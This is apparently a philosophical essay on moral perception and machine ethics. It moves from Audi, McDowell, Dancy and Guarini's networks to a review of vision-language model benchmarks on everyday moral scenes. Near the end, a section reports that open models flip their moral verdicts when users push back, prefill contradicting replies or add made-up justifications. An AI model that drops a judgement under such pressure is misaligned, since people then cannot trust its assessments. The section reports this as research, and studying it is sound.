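Audi distinguishes what is *perceptual* from what is *perceptible*. Colours, shapes and movements are perceptual, because the senses represent them directly. Wrongness is only perceptible. We can perceive it by perceiving the features that make an act wrong, but we should not expect a mental picture of it. When a man deliberately spills hot tea on his wife's hand because she embarrassed him, an onlooker sees the movement and the scald, and may feel revulsion. Audi thinks that this sense of wrongness combines with the ordinary seeing into one experience.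 The onlooker does not infer the wrongness, just as someone who hears a tune in the wind blowing through drainpipes does not infer the tune.

His example of a man slashing another man's tyres shows how much an onlooker may need to know beyond what she sees. She can see the slashing, but the wrong also depends on the car belonging to somebody else, which she may already know. She must also understand, at least roughly, why destroying another person's property matters. If she learned that the man was slashing his own tyres to stop himself from driving drunk, she would see the same act but would no longer see a wrong.

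Audi has therefore defended a weaker view than the identity claim. On his account, people may well perceive that the tyre-slashing is wrong, but they do not classify it as wrong by its appearance alone. His distinction is harder to apply to a classifier, which might output "wrong" without any intermediate step an engineer could recognise as inference. Its classification would then be fast and direct, as moral perception is supposed to be. But for Audi the perceiver also has some sense of how the wrongness is connected to the features that produce it, and a correct label is not evidence that a classifier has this sense.

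He also accepts that some wrongs, such as plagiarism, are not perceptible. Someone can read every word of a plagiarized essay without perceiving the theft, because the original is somewhere else. Negligence is often imperceptible in the same way.

### Noticing the woman on the train

Jonna Vance and Preston Werner make a more modest proposal. They claim that human attention tends to go to morally relevant features, such as a person wincing in pain, and that this is enough to serve the purposes for which some philosophers have wanted moral perception. They don't claim that anyone perceives wrongness. Hutton (2023) explains and then criticises their proposal in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*.

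Vance and Werner use an example from the philosopher Lawrence Blum, in which only one of two seated subway passengers notices that a woman nearby is uncomfortable. Both can see her equally well, but their attention differs. Vance and Werner say that a good person is more likely to notice her and less likely to be mistaken about whether she is suffering. Attention also picks out her discomfort from everything else in the carriage as a situation that calls for a moral response. Hutton adds experimental evidence that people report what appears on part of a screen more accurately when arrows direct their attention there than when the arrows direct it elsewhere.

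This is the easiest account for an engineer to copy. Greenberg's moral-scene assessment is already meant to identify the minds in a scene and whatever might hurt them. But Vance and Werner deliberately leave open which features are morally relevant, while an engineer must either list them or obtain examples from people who already know what to look for.

Hutton agrees that attention matters but argues that it cannot produce moral knowledge by itself, because much of what matters cannot be seen. For example, a politician may use an innocent-sounding phrase that some listeners recognise as a racist signal, and a listener has to know the phrase's history to judge the remark. Hutton also points out that "she is wincing" does not entail "he ought to stop", and that paying closer attention to the wince does not close this logical gap.

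Hutton's other objection concerns people whose moral views change because of something they see. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed that progress could justify capital punishment. Then he watched an execution in Paris, heard the severed head drop into the box, and decided that no theory of progress could justify it. He already knew that guillotines cut off heads. Hutton argues that if the experience had only drawn Tolstoy's attention to such facts, Tolstoy should have applied his old theory to them and kept believing it. Hutton thinks emotion explains the change better.

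A defender of attention could answer that Tolstoy also believed that killing was terrible, and that the sight made this belief impossible to ignore. Either way, seeing the guillotine would not have changed the output of a classifier trained to approve of executions. A sharper picture would only have increased its confidence that this was an execution, and therefore its confidence in approving of it.

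### Two ladders

Two men each lend a neighbour a ladder. Each ladder has a weak rung but looks sound, and both men believe it is. In both cases the rung snaps and the neighbour breaks a wrist. Three weeks earlier, the manufacturer had posted a warning letter to every buyer. The first man's letter has been lying unopened on his hall table since. The second man's letter went to a house he left years ago, and the new owner threw it away.

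Most people would call the first man negligent and the second unlucky. Films of the two loans could look identical, as with the two clips of the man taking a bicycle. Even a device that read the men's thoughts as they handed over the ladders would find the same belief in both, because the men differ in what they had reason to know. A camera in the first man's hall might show the envelope, but someone would still have to know what was in it and that the man should have opened it.

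Small changes to the first man's case can change the verdict again.

| Change | Probable effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| The letter arrived an hour before the loan | Not negligent, or barely |
| The envelope looked like an advertisement | Less clearly negligent |
| He had just come home after three weeks in hospital | Probably not negligent |
| He hires out ladders for a living | More seriously negligent |
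| The neighbour is a roofer who said he would check it | People will disagree |

Jonathan Dancy used negligence to make this kind of point in 2011, in a comment on an essay by Colin Allen, a philosopher who works on machine morality. Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that Aristotle was the forefather of particularism, because he held that "judgment depends on perception" of the particular case.

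In a comment on Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*, Dancy wrote that there are no general criteria for negligence, although people who are competent with the concept can tell, case by case, whether someone has been negligent. He added that no rules settle the further questions of whether the negligence was culpable and how to respond. In his view, this is why the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, leaves such matters to the jury.

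Lawyers do have something that looks like a general criterion. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand considered the case of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. He proposed comparing the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

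*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that opening his post costs the ladder owner £1 worth of time, and that leaving it unopened has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an injury costing £20,000. Then *P* × *L* is £2, so he should have opened it. If the chance is 1 in 50,000, *P* × *L* is only 40p, and he has done nothing wrong. The formula is difficult to apply in a real case because the relevant *P* is the risk that a sensible person in his position would have foreseen, and estimating it already requires some idea of what he ought to have known.

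Dancy's claim that there are no general criteria seems too strong, since the Restatement lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of avoiding it as factors for courts to consider. But he could reasonably answer that these factors organise a jury's judgement and do not replace it. A machine with Hand's formula would have a list of what to look for, but it would still need to judge how much care was enough.

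### What Dancy and Allen disagreed about

Allen opened his essay by saying that machines capable of following moral principles were still a remote prospect. Dancy replied that we want machines to select an appropriate response in complicated new situations, as a wise person would, rather than follow principles. They need not have the concept of appropriateness or regret the duties they could not perform.

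Dancy even suggested how to build such machines. Connectionist machines, now usually called neural networks, might learn from earlier cases under guidance, much as children do. Each child has to learn for herself, but engineers could copy one machine's trained connections into many others, quickly giving them the same practical competence. Dancy did not mention that this would also copy the first machine's faults.

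Allen largely agreed with Dancy about principles. He saw ethical theories mainly as ways to evaluate actions afterwards, and "maximise overall well-being" as a rule of thumb that may or may not matter in the next case. But he understood Dancy to mean that nobody had any idea how to give machines subtle judgement and that nobody should try. Dancy replied that he had meant only machines that follow moral principles in the right way. So neither had a working example, but they disagreed less about whether to build such machines than the first round of comments suggested.

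### McDowell and shapelessness

Even if negligent acts don't look alike, they might share some other feature that an outsider could learn to recognise. The philosopher John McDowell doubts that the acts a moral concept covers must share any such feature. In his 1979 paper *Virtue and Reason*, he describes a kind person's reliable sensitivity to what kindness requires as "a sort of perceptual capacity". The kind person need not have the concept of kindness or be able to explain what she is responding to.

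In a 1981 paper, McDowell considered someone who tries to learn a moral concept from outside. This person does not understand why people in the community admire or condemn things, and looks only for a non-evaluative feature that the examples share. For "cruel", the examples might include burning a cat, repeating a schoolboy's nickname, reading a love letter aloud at dinner and saying nothing to someone who is waiting for news. McDowell claims that these acts need not share any such feature, and that they belong together only from the point of view of someone who understands what is bad about them. Philosophers call this claim *shapelessness*, where a concept's "shape" is a real similarity shared by all the things it applies to and by nothing else.

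Shapelessness matters to the dispute over whether a thick concept separates into a description and an evaluation. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* describes the opposing view that someone can master the descriptive part without the evaluation, because that part has its own shape. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks the two parts are inseparable has to accept shapelessness, and with it a radical form of particularism. In *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Smith is sympathetic to McDowell but warns that his talk of perception can make moral knowledge sound like a series of separate facts we simply receive through the senses.

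### Jackson, Pettit and Smith's reply

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith's *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) starts from how we reach moral judgements. In its example, we hear that someone broke a promise, and we think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we decide it was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first opinion. Each time, a piece of descriptive information changes our verdict.

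They argue that a moral word must follow some descriptive pattern, though the pattern may be too complicated for anyone to state. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) traces their objection to the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. We learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. If the examples had nothing in common apart from the word, it would be a mystery how we do this and how we agree with one another.

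Particularists can reply that the examples are alike in being cruel, and that learners come to recognize cruelty by coming to care about what is bad in the examples. This seems true of children, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a child who cares must still judge the next case from its facts alone.

The two views have different consequences for a classifier trained on thousands of acts labelled "cruel" or "not cruel". If McDowell is right, the classifier will find a pattern that fits the examples, since many patterns always do, but that pattern need not be cruelty. The classifier may do well on test cases that resemble its training examples and fail on a new sort of cruelty that any decent person would recognise at once. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, cruel acts share a pattern, and the classifier may find it if it has the relevant facts, enough examples and a tendency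 to generalise roughly as people do.

A classifier that judged every new case correctly would be a problem for McDowell's view. Because it would compute its answers from numbers, it would provide a non-evaluative specification of what counts as cruel, even if that specification ran to billions of terms. McDowell might reply that such a specification is no more a shape than a very long list is, or that the machine must somehow have acquired an evaluative outlook. No such classifier exists, and an accurate but imperfect one is compatible with both views.

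The reply from Jackson, Pettit and Smith also promises less than a supporter of perceptual grounding needs. Let *d* stand for everything true of a situation, *V*(*d*) for the correct verdict and *C*(*d*) for what the camera records. Their argument supports a pattern that connects *d* with *V*(*d*). The classifier receives only *C*(*d*). For the two ladders,

*C*(*d*₁) = *C*(*d*₂), but *V*(*d*₁) ≠ *V*(*d*₂)

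No classifier that works from the films alone can be right about both men, however it was trained. Suppose there are 1,000 such films, and 100 of the lenders had left the letter unopened. A program that always answers "not negligent" is right about 90% of the lenders but never detects negligence. To do better, it would need information about the letters as well as the films.

### Guarini's network

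Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, trained neural networks to test Dancy's suggestion about them. In his 2010 paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he used small networks to question whether neural networks support Dancy's view. A later article in the journal *Topoi* describes in detail a network that Guarini calls the Moral Case Classifier.

The network receives a case as a series of phrases, such as "Jill", "kills", "Jack" and "in self-defence", with no perceptual input. Each phrase is represented by a fixed set of numbers. The vocabulary consists of two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units that process the case, one output unit, and 24 further units that hold a copy of the previous step, so that earlier phrases can affect the final output.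 During training, the correct output was 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. It learned much better when he also gave it a verdict on each part of a case as that part was processed.

Some of the cases come from a famous argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a sick violinist. He will die if you unplug him during the next nine months. Thomson compares this with pregnancy after rape. Guarini gave the two cases different verdicts, which he did not endorse, because he wanted to know how cases could seem similar to someone who had judged them differently.

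| Case | The network's answer |
|---|---|
| Allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden (33 test cases) | Permissible in all 33 |
| Killing someone to escape an imposed burden (33 test cases) | Impermissible in all 33 |
| "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence | Impermissible |
| "Jill [unknown word] Jack and freedom from imposed burden results" | Permissible |

The network never saw "Jill kills Jack" on its own during training. Its answer to that case suggests that it had learned to count killing against an action, and its answer to the case with the unknown word suggests that it counted freedom from a burden in an action's favour.

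Guarini then examined how the 24 hidden units represented all 326 cases. Each case is a point in a 24-dimensional space, and cases that the network treats alike lie close together. Guarini had not specified which cases were similar, so this arrangement was a by-product of learning the verdicts. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and relief from extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible side. By one measure of distance, an example of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible.

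He concludes that the network behaves as though it had *contributory standards*, which are principles such as "killing counts against an action" that other considerations can outweigh. He thinks this arrangement would be hard to explain if "killing to escape a burden" were a single indivisible reason, as an extreme particularist might say. Dancy had hoped that networks would show how someone can learn right from wrong without moral principles, but this one seems to have learned something very like principles without being taught any.

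The result is weaker evidence against Dancy than it seems, because the training cases may have produced it. Guarini wrote them using a few reusable phrases, and a network that has to summarise such cases will probably learn to give each phrase a weight. Real cases of negligence are not built from a fixed set of phrases. Guarini also warns that his findings may not hold for more complex networks, and he does not rule out moral patterns too complicated to state in ordinary language.

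Guarini acknowledges other limits. Rape and enslavement have no phrase in common, so the network could not classify both as violations of a person's autonomy. Adding the word "autonomy" might require retraining the network on all its old cases, whereas a person who grasps a new concept can see old cases differently at once. The network also depends on somebody to describe the situation, and Guarini points out that people often judge what they see or hear. For the ladders, somebody would have to supply the phrase "had reason to know", and deciding reliably when that phrase applies is most of the task of judging negligence. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), he adds that the network cannot represent its reasons to itself or offer them to anyone else.

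### Graff and the shared form of life

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024), Joris Graff argues that neither rules nor examples will give machines full moral competence. He draws on McDowell and other philosophers influenced by Aristotle. They hold that moral competence requires moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant and how. Nobody can write this skill down as instructions.

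Graff thinks machines with fixed rules are too rigid, because new situations keep raising considerations the rules do not cover. Fuller handled such cases by looking to the rule's purpose. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that giving a machine the purpose as another rule would not solve the problem, because the machine would have to interpret that rule too.

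Graff argues that machines that learn from examples have a different problem. Any set of examples fits many possible categories, as Yudkowsky's counting argument showed, so a learner needs some tendency to generalize in one way rather than another. People get much of this tendency from what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a *form of life*, the shared activities and reactions within which their words make sense. A child who hears "you should have looked" after knocking over her brother already knows what it is to be hurt, to be in a hurry and to have someone angry with her, so she can guess why the remark might also apply to an unopened letter. A machine without this background may learn the same examples and extend them in a way that no human would.

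Graff thinks artificial moral agents may still be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where moral sensitivity plays a smaller part. This is appealing for an office that allocates public housing, which has to apply standards it can explain to strangers and should not depend much on an official's feel for each applicant. Deciding whether to tell a dying friend an unwelcome truth depends much more on a feel for the person. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man who asks a phone app whether doctors should keep his father alive, follows its advice and sleeps soundly. Sparrow finds this shallow even if the advice is good, because the decision belongs to the son in a way that a mortgage calculation does not.

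Negligence does not fit this exception neatly. Courts apply it to strangers as a public standard, yet they often leave the decision to a jury of ordinary people who presumably share the form of life in question. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) also doubts that public institutions can do without moral perception. She argues that judges have to see the defendant as a particular person with a life of their own, and is mostly pessimistic about using AI for this work.

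But van Grunsven also gives a reason to be careful about relying on a shared form of life. She describes how communities teach their members what to notice, sometimes badly. Non-autistic people, for example, have long misread autistic people's movements and expressions as meaningless, partly because of the form of life they shared with one another. A machine that learned from them would make the same mistake, though someone might also use its records to show non-autistic people what they had been missing.

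### Railton's infants

Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful about learning from examples. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he asks how a machine could learn to reliably detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately, and his answer relies on an analogy with language. He argues that infants hear a great deal of speech and learn grammar by constantly predicting what comes next and correcting themselves, whereas many researchers once thought that children hear too little speech to learn a grammar and must be born with one. Language software has also learned a good deal about grammar and meaning without anyone programming in the rules.

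Railton thinks infants learn about people in a similar way. By nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do from how they behave, and by twelve to sixteen months they can relate means to ends. They gradually learn that other people may want different things, know less than they do, or believe something false. An infant who did not learn this would be very bad at predicting other people, the most important objects in her world. By the age of three or four, children question a rule from someone in authority if they think it causes harm or is unfair, although nobody has given them a definition of unfairness. Railton suggests that a machine could use general learning methods to extract the same kind of structure from human interaction.

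In his view, the machine could model people's inner states from their behaviour and give weight to their goals when choosing what to do, without needing human feelings. He compares this with a translation program, which may feel no nostalgia when it reads the French line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" but still choose "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" over the flat "Where are the snows of previous years?"

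This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a concept without a definition or a common appearance can't be learned, and language models have since learned a great deal about moral judgement from text. It is a less complete answer to Graff. Railton's infant learns about people because she depends on them for food and comfort, which gives her a reason to care how they react. A machine that only predicts people has no such reason, which is the gap Yudkowsky pointed out to Barnett. Somebody would have to give it one and decide how much each person's goals should count.

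Negligence would test his proposal well, because the machine would have to model what a man *should* have known as well as what he knew. An infant's growing understanding of false belief explains how she might learn that the ladder owner thought his ladder was safe. To blame him for thinking so, she also has to learn how much attention people may expect from one another, which might reasonably differ in a society with more ladders or more junk mail.

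## Vision-language models judging everyday scenes

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It can process a photograph of a street, and it has also been trained on a vast amount of writing about what people should and shouldn't do. Guarini's network, by contrast, received its cases as ready-made phrases, and Facebook's nudity classifier received pictures but no information about what the rule was for.

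*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language models as visual encoders integrated with language models. In a common design, the software cuts the picture into small squares. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, makes 576 of them from one image. The encoder, a network usually trained on captioned pictures, converts each square into a list of numbers, and a further layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted squares and the user's question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. If the encoder has lost a detail, such as which way a child is looking, the language model can only guess it.

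If a language model's moral judgement were flawed only because the model couldn't perceive the scene, adding a camera should largely fix the problem. But a model with a camera can still fail in at least three ways. Suppose a man is mowing his lawn and a small child is running towards him. The model may not see the child. It may see her but not register that she matters, which is a failure of what Graff calls moral sensitivity, the skill of picking out what matters. Or it may recognise the danger and still advise the man to finish the row. More labelled pictures would help mainly with the first failure, so it matters whether a test can distinguish the three.

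### Choosing an action in EgoNormia

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 videos recorded with wearable cameras. The model chooses one of five actions, including "none", then one of five justifications, and marks every action that would be sensible. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Helping at once would be cooperative but unsafe, so the correct answer is to get to dry ground first.

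People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time. The researchers also tested models with no video, and with a written description of the scene in its place, to find out how much the video contributed.

| Model | No picture | Written description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
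| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | Not tested | 53.7% |

Without a picture, the models scored below the 25.3% they would have got by always choosing the same option, partly because the researchers had removed questions that a model could answer without the video. Even so, the video clearly helped. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that language cannot fully capture things like spatial relations and visible emotions. The comparison doesn't quite show this, since another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote all the descriptions and may have described the scenes badly.

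The results from written descriptions are better evidence of where the models fail. GPT-4o and o3-mini read the same descriptions, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, got about twice as many questions right. Neither model saw the scenes, so the difference must come from how they used the facts in the descriptions.

The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on 100 tasks and sorted the errors. They attributed more than 70% to normative reasoning and less than 25% to perception. The most common error was misjudging which actions were sensible in the situation. Better models made a larger share of their errors in deciding which of two conflicting norms should take priority, and people made the largest share. But perception and reasoning errors are hard to separate. Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook one scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to support the lift. The researchers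 count misinterpreting a situation as a reasoning error, but it could as easily be counted as a perception error. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

Another experiment supports their conclusion without relying on that sorting. Giving GPT-4o five solved examples from similar situations raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while five random examples raised it only to 41.3%. The examples did not improve how well GPT-4o perceived the images, so it had probably been missing the relevant norms, though it may also have learned which kinds of answers score well on this test.

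The human score is somewhat inflated because the test leaves out most of the disputed cases, and people tend to agree on the rest. Two validators checked every question, the researchers settled disagreements, and the process rejected 58.3% of the initial material. All the annotators were from the United States. The models received one frame per second, tiled into a single image, with no sound.

### Writing out the reasons in NoRA

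Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the philosopher Seth Lazar, argue in *NoRA* that the multiple-choice format is itself the problem. Nobody hands an agent a menu of options in real life, they point out, so a test that supplies one leaves out the work of thinking up reasonable actions. People who reviewed EgoNormia's official answers for the paper also often disagreed with them. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer concerned clearing up afterwards and left out the safety of the mowing itself. In another clip, the answer concerned a bottle and left out the immediate safety of a child. A model that lost marks on these questions may have given a better answer than the official one.

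Li and colleagues therefore re-annotated such clips. An annotator finds a decision moment of about five seconds and writes down the visible facts, then the reasons those facts support, then the actions those reasons support. For the mower and the child, an annotator might write "a child is running towards the mower", then "the blade could injure her", then "stop the mower". Several actions may be reasonable in the same scene. Annotating one clip takes 30 to 45 minutes. People annotated 190 clips, writing about seven facts, five reasons and three actions for each, and a language model, GPT-5.4, annotated another 1,230.

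The model under test writes an open-ended answer, which software breaks down into the same kind of chain and compares with the annotation. The comparison gives three scores between 0 and 1, for the actions (*Q*<sub>A</sub>), the facts (*Q*<sub>F</sub>), and whether the right facts and reasons support the right actions (*Q*<sub>S</sub>). The overall score is their geometric mean:

*R* = (*Q*<sub>A</sub> × *Q*<sub>F</sub> × *Q*<sub>S</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>

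If a model scores 0.8 for actions, 0.8 for facts and 0.3 for support, an ordinary average gives it 0.63, while this formula gives it about 0.58. A model therefore gains less from sensible-sounding actions that it cannot justify.

The 12 models usually found plausible actions and relevant facts, but they missed much of the range of reasonable actions and attached the wrong support to the ones they chose. This suggests that their weakness lies more in picking out what matters than in seeing the scene. NoRA provides better evidence of this than EgoNormia because it scores the steps separately. It still can't fully separate the first two steps, seeing and picking out what matters, because the annotators wrote down only facts they thought relevant, so a model that detected the child but left her out as irrelevant loses the same marks as one that never detected her.

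The headline results compare models with other models and include no human score for comparison. With the most explicit instructions, GPT-5.2 reached 69.6% of GPT-5.4's score. GPT-5.4, which had received the annotators' own instructions, scored only about 0.55 against the human annotations. It is hard to know how bad that is, because a second person would presumably not score 1 either. When two people independently annotated the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 for possible actions but 0.61 for the single action they would choose.

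The overall score, *R*, also stays fairly high when the reasons are wrong. When the researchers kept the actions and facts from the human annotations but substituted wrong reasons, the result still scored 0.83. *Q*<sub>S</sub> is therefore the score to use, rather than *R*, for judging whether a model acts for the right reasons.

### Several actions for one picture

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the picture fixed and varies the action. It has 8,444 computer-generated pictures and 21,977 short descriptions of actions someone might take in them. Three people rated each action from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable) and said whether they had based their rating on the text, the picture or both. The raters cited the text alone for fewer than one action in five.

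The researchers tested three small open models (LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All six scored high, between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1, on NDCG@5, a common measure of how closely a model's ranking of actions matches the human ranking, with most weight on the top places.

The second measure uses pairs of actions for the same picture, where the actions' average human ratings differ by at least one point. It checks whether the model also gives a higher rating to the action people rated higher. A tie counts as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The models scored between 0.53 and 0.62.

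Park and colleagues explain the difference by saying that models get the rough level of an action right but fail at finer comparisons within one scene. The arithmetic of the first measure also matters. In its simplest version, each action contributes its human rating, divided by 1 for first place, by about 1.58 for second and by 2 for third. The total is then divided by the best total possible. For three actions that people rated 4, 3 and 2:

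| Model's order | Total | Score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 4 + 1.89 + 1 = 6.89 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 3 + 2.52 + 1 = 6.52 | 0.95 | 2 of 3 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 + 1.89 + 2 = 5.89 | 0.85 | 0 of 3 |
| Random, on average | 6.39 | 0.93 | 1.5 of 3 |

A model that ranks the actions in reverse order still scores 0.85, and one that guesses averages 0.93. These ratings are invented, and other versions of the formula deduct more for mistakes, so we can't infer from these numbers what guessing would score on the real data. But the table shows that a score of 0.94 can be almost uninformative when there are few actions to rank and none has a rating near zero.

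People also fall short of a perfect score on the second measure. When the researchers compared each rater with the other two, the rater ordered 71.8% of pairs the same way. The best model's score was therefore a little over halfway between chance and a typical person's score. When the researchers removed the actions that people disagreed about most, the human score rose to 79.9% and the best model's to 66.4%, so human disagreement does not explain the gap.

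### The opened bottle of water

One picture in the test shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight. One of the actions is accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger after feeling overheated. Another is pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle.

Accepting the water sounds unwise from the text alone, since we warn people about opened drinks from strangers. With the picture, the offer looks more like ordinary kindness. The raters judged accepting it neutral and said that both text and picture had mattered. The text was enough for the second action, because pressuring someone to drink is plainly harmful. If the average ratings were 3 for accepting and 1.3 for pressuring, the pair would count because they differ by more than a point.

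| Model's rating for accepting | For pressuring | Mark | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | The model weighs the scene much as people do |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | It still finds the stranger's bottle suspicious |
| 2 | 2 | ½ | It treats every opened bottle as equally risky |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | It reacts more to the stranger than to the pressure |

The model in the second row gets a full score, but it might not have used the picture at all, because the two sentences are enough to get the order right. This may be partly why models did relatively well, at about 60% to 70%, on pairs like this one, in which one action depends on the text and the other on both the text and the picture. They did worst when one action depended on the picture alone and the other on both, averaging close to chance.

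The next part of the test covers the explanation. For example, the model in the second row might write that an older man is offering water to a flushed young woman on a sunny street, that nobody should accept an opened drink from a stranger, and that its rating is 2. Everything it says about the picture is true, but a second model, acting as a checker, has to decide whether the verdict would plausibly change if the picture were removed. Here it wouldn't, so the checker records that the explanation depends on the text, whereas the raters had said it should depend on both the text and the picture.

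The models' most common failure was leaving the picture out of their explanations. Where people had relied on the picture, between 54% and 79% of the models' explanations depended on the text alone or on nothing in particular. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never invented visual details to support a verdict, but it left the picture out of its explanations more often than any other model.

The researchers then took the explanations that did seem to depend on the picture, replaced the picture with a plain grey patch, and asked the same model again. The rating moved by a point or more in only 31% to 44% of cases. When they removed the text behind text-based explanations, the rating moved that much in 49% to 63% of cases. The low figure for pictures is harder to dismiss than the comparison with text, which is a little unfair because the text names the action, and without it the model has nothing to rate.

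The model in the example identified the sunshine and the flushed face, so its failure came at a later step. It may not have recognized that these details matter, or it may have recognized this and judged that being hot does not justify the risk. MM-SCALE can show whether a model uses a picture or only describes it, but not which of these two reasons explains why the picture went unused. The checker also agreed with human reviewers on only 71.5% of the explanations they examined.

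### The same dilemma in words and in pictures

A more direct way to separate seeing from judging is to give a model the same facts in different forms. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (March 2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues did this with more than 84,000 versions of moral dilemmas, many of them about sacrificing some people to save others. Each dilemma came as a short text, as a picture in the style of a sandbox video game with the dilemma written in it, or as a caption. The model wrote the caption itself by describing the picture and copying out its text, then used that caption to decide. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash, LLaMA-3.2-90B, LLaVA-v1.6-34B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

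When dilemmas were presented as text, most models chose to act more often as the number of lives saved went up. LLaMA-3.2-90B acted about 10% of the time when this would save one person and sacrifice ten, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten and sacrifice one. With pictures, it acted between 30% and 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely acted in the text dilemmas but almost always did when they were shown as pictures. A personal benefit lowered its odds of acting by about 16% with text but raised them by about 58% with pictures.

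Yang and colleagues checked that this was not caused by the models misreading the pictures. All six models transcribed the text in the pictures with more than 95% similarity, so they could read how many people would die. The captions also mostly produced the same response to numbers as the plain text did. The researchers suggest that pictures trigger something like fast, intuitive thinking in people, and that companies have trained their models to be careful mainly with text.

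In the caption condition, the model writes the facts down before it decides, and in the picture condition it apparently does not. Writing things down helps language models with many kinds of problem, so the difference between the conditions may come as much from the captions helping as from the pictures hurting. A model that can copy out a sentence when asked may also fail to take account of it while answering another question. The design shows that the failure comes after the model is able to read the words, but not whether the model ignores the numbers or considers them and gives them no weight.

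Some of what the researchers count as damage is debatable. In text, the models preferred to save the young over the old, women over men and the less educated over the well educated. With pictures, most of these preferences shrank towards zero. Someone who thinks a rescue should not depend on schooling will see this as an improvement, although the models also became less inclined to prefer humans to animals.

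The effect was not universal. Gemini-2.5-flash stayed fairly consistent in several of the experiments, and the larger Qwen model was more consistent than the smaller one.

### Small changes that flip a verdict

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model keeps its moral verdict when something irrelevant changes. They recorded the verdicts of 23 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Gemma families on photographs with short texts, which experts had labelled as morally acceptable or not, and then tried five ways of changing those verdicts.

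| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Starting the model's reply with words that contradict its view | 63% |
| Telling the model that it is wrong, up to five times | 59% |
| Adding a made-up justification to the question | 43% |
| Writing the made-up justification on the picture | 25% |
| Putting a tick or a cross on the picture | 13% |

The average was 40.3%. The first change inflates this figure because the experimenters write the start of the answer, and the model has to contradict that text to recover. Without that change, the average is about 35%, which is still high.

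The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to perception, because the same kind of false claim flipped far more verdicts when it appeared in the question than when it appeared on the picture. The researchers think the models rely more on text than on images, which fits what Park and colleagues found. They also warn against treating it as a strength when a model ignores the pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B changed only about 2% of its verdicts when a tick or a cross appeared, probably because it detected so little in the pictures to begin with.

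The scene stays the same in all five tests, so a flip is unlikely to mean that the model saw it correctly once and wrongly the next time. The model could have weighed the new claim badly, given in, or never had a settled view. A flip counts even if the first verdict was wrong. The third test works only if the added claim is irrelevant. In one example, the claim is that a refugee is a criminal for stealing, which does not justify taking away his children and leaving them without care. But a model should change its verdict if it is told that the man riding off on the bicycle owns it.

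Neither a model's size nor its age kept it from changing its verdict when a user disagreed, and larger Qwen and Gemma models were often more likely to do so than smaller ones. Instructions to follow safety policies, review the answer or rephrase the input restored the original verdict in 22% to 38% of these cases on average.

### Disagreeing with the model

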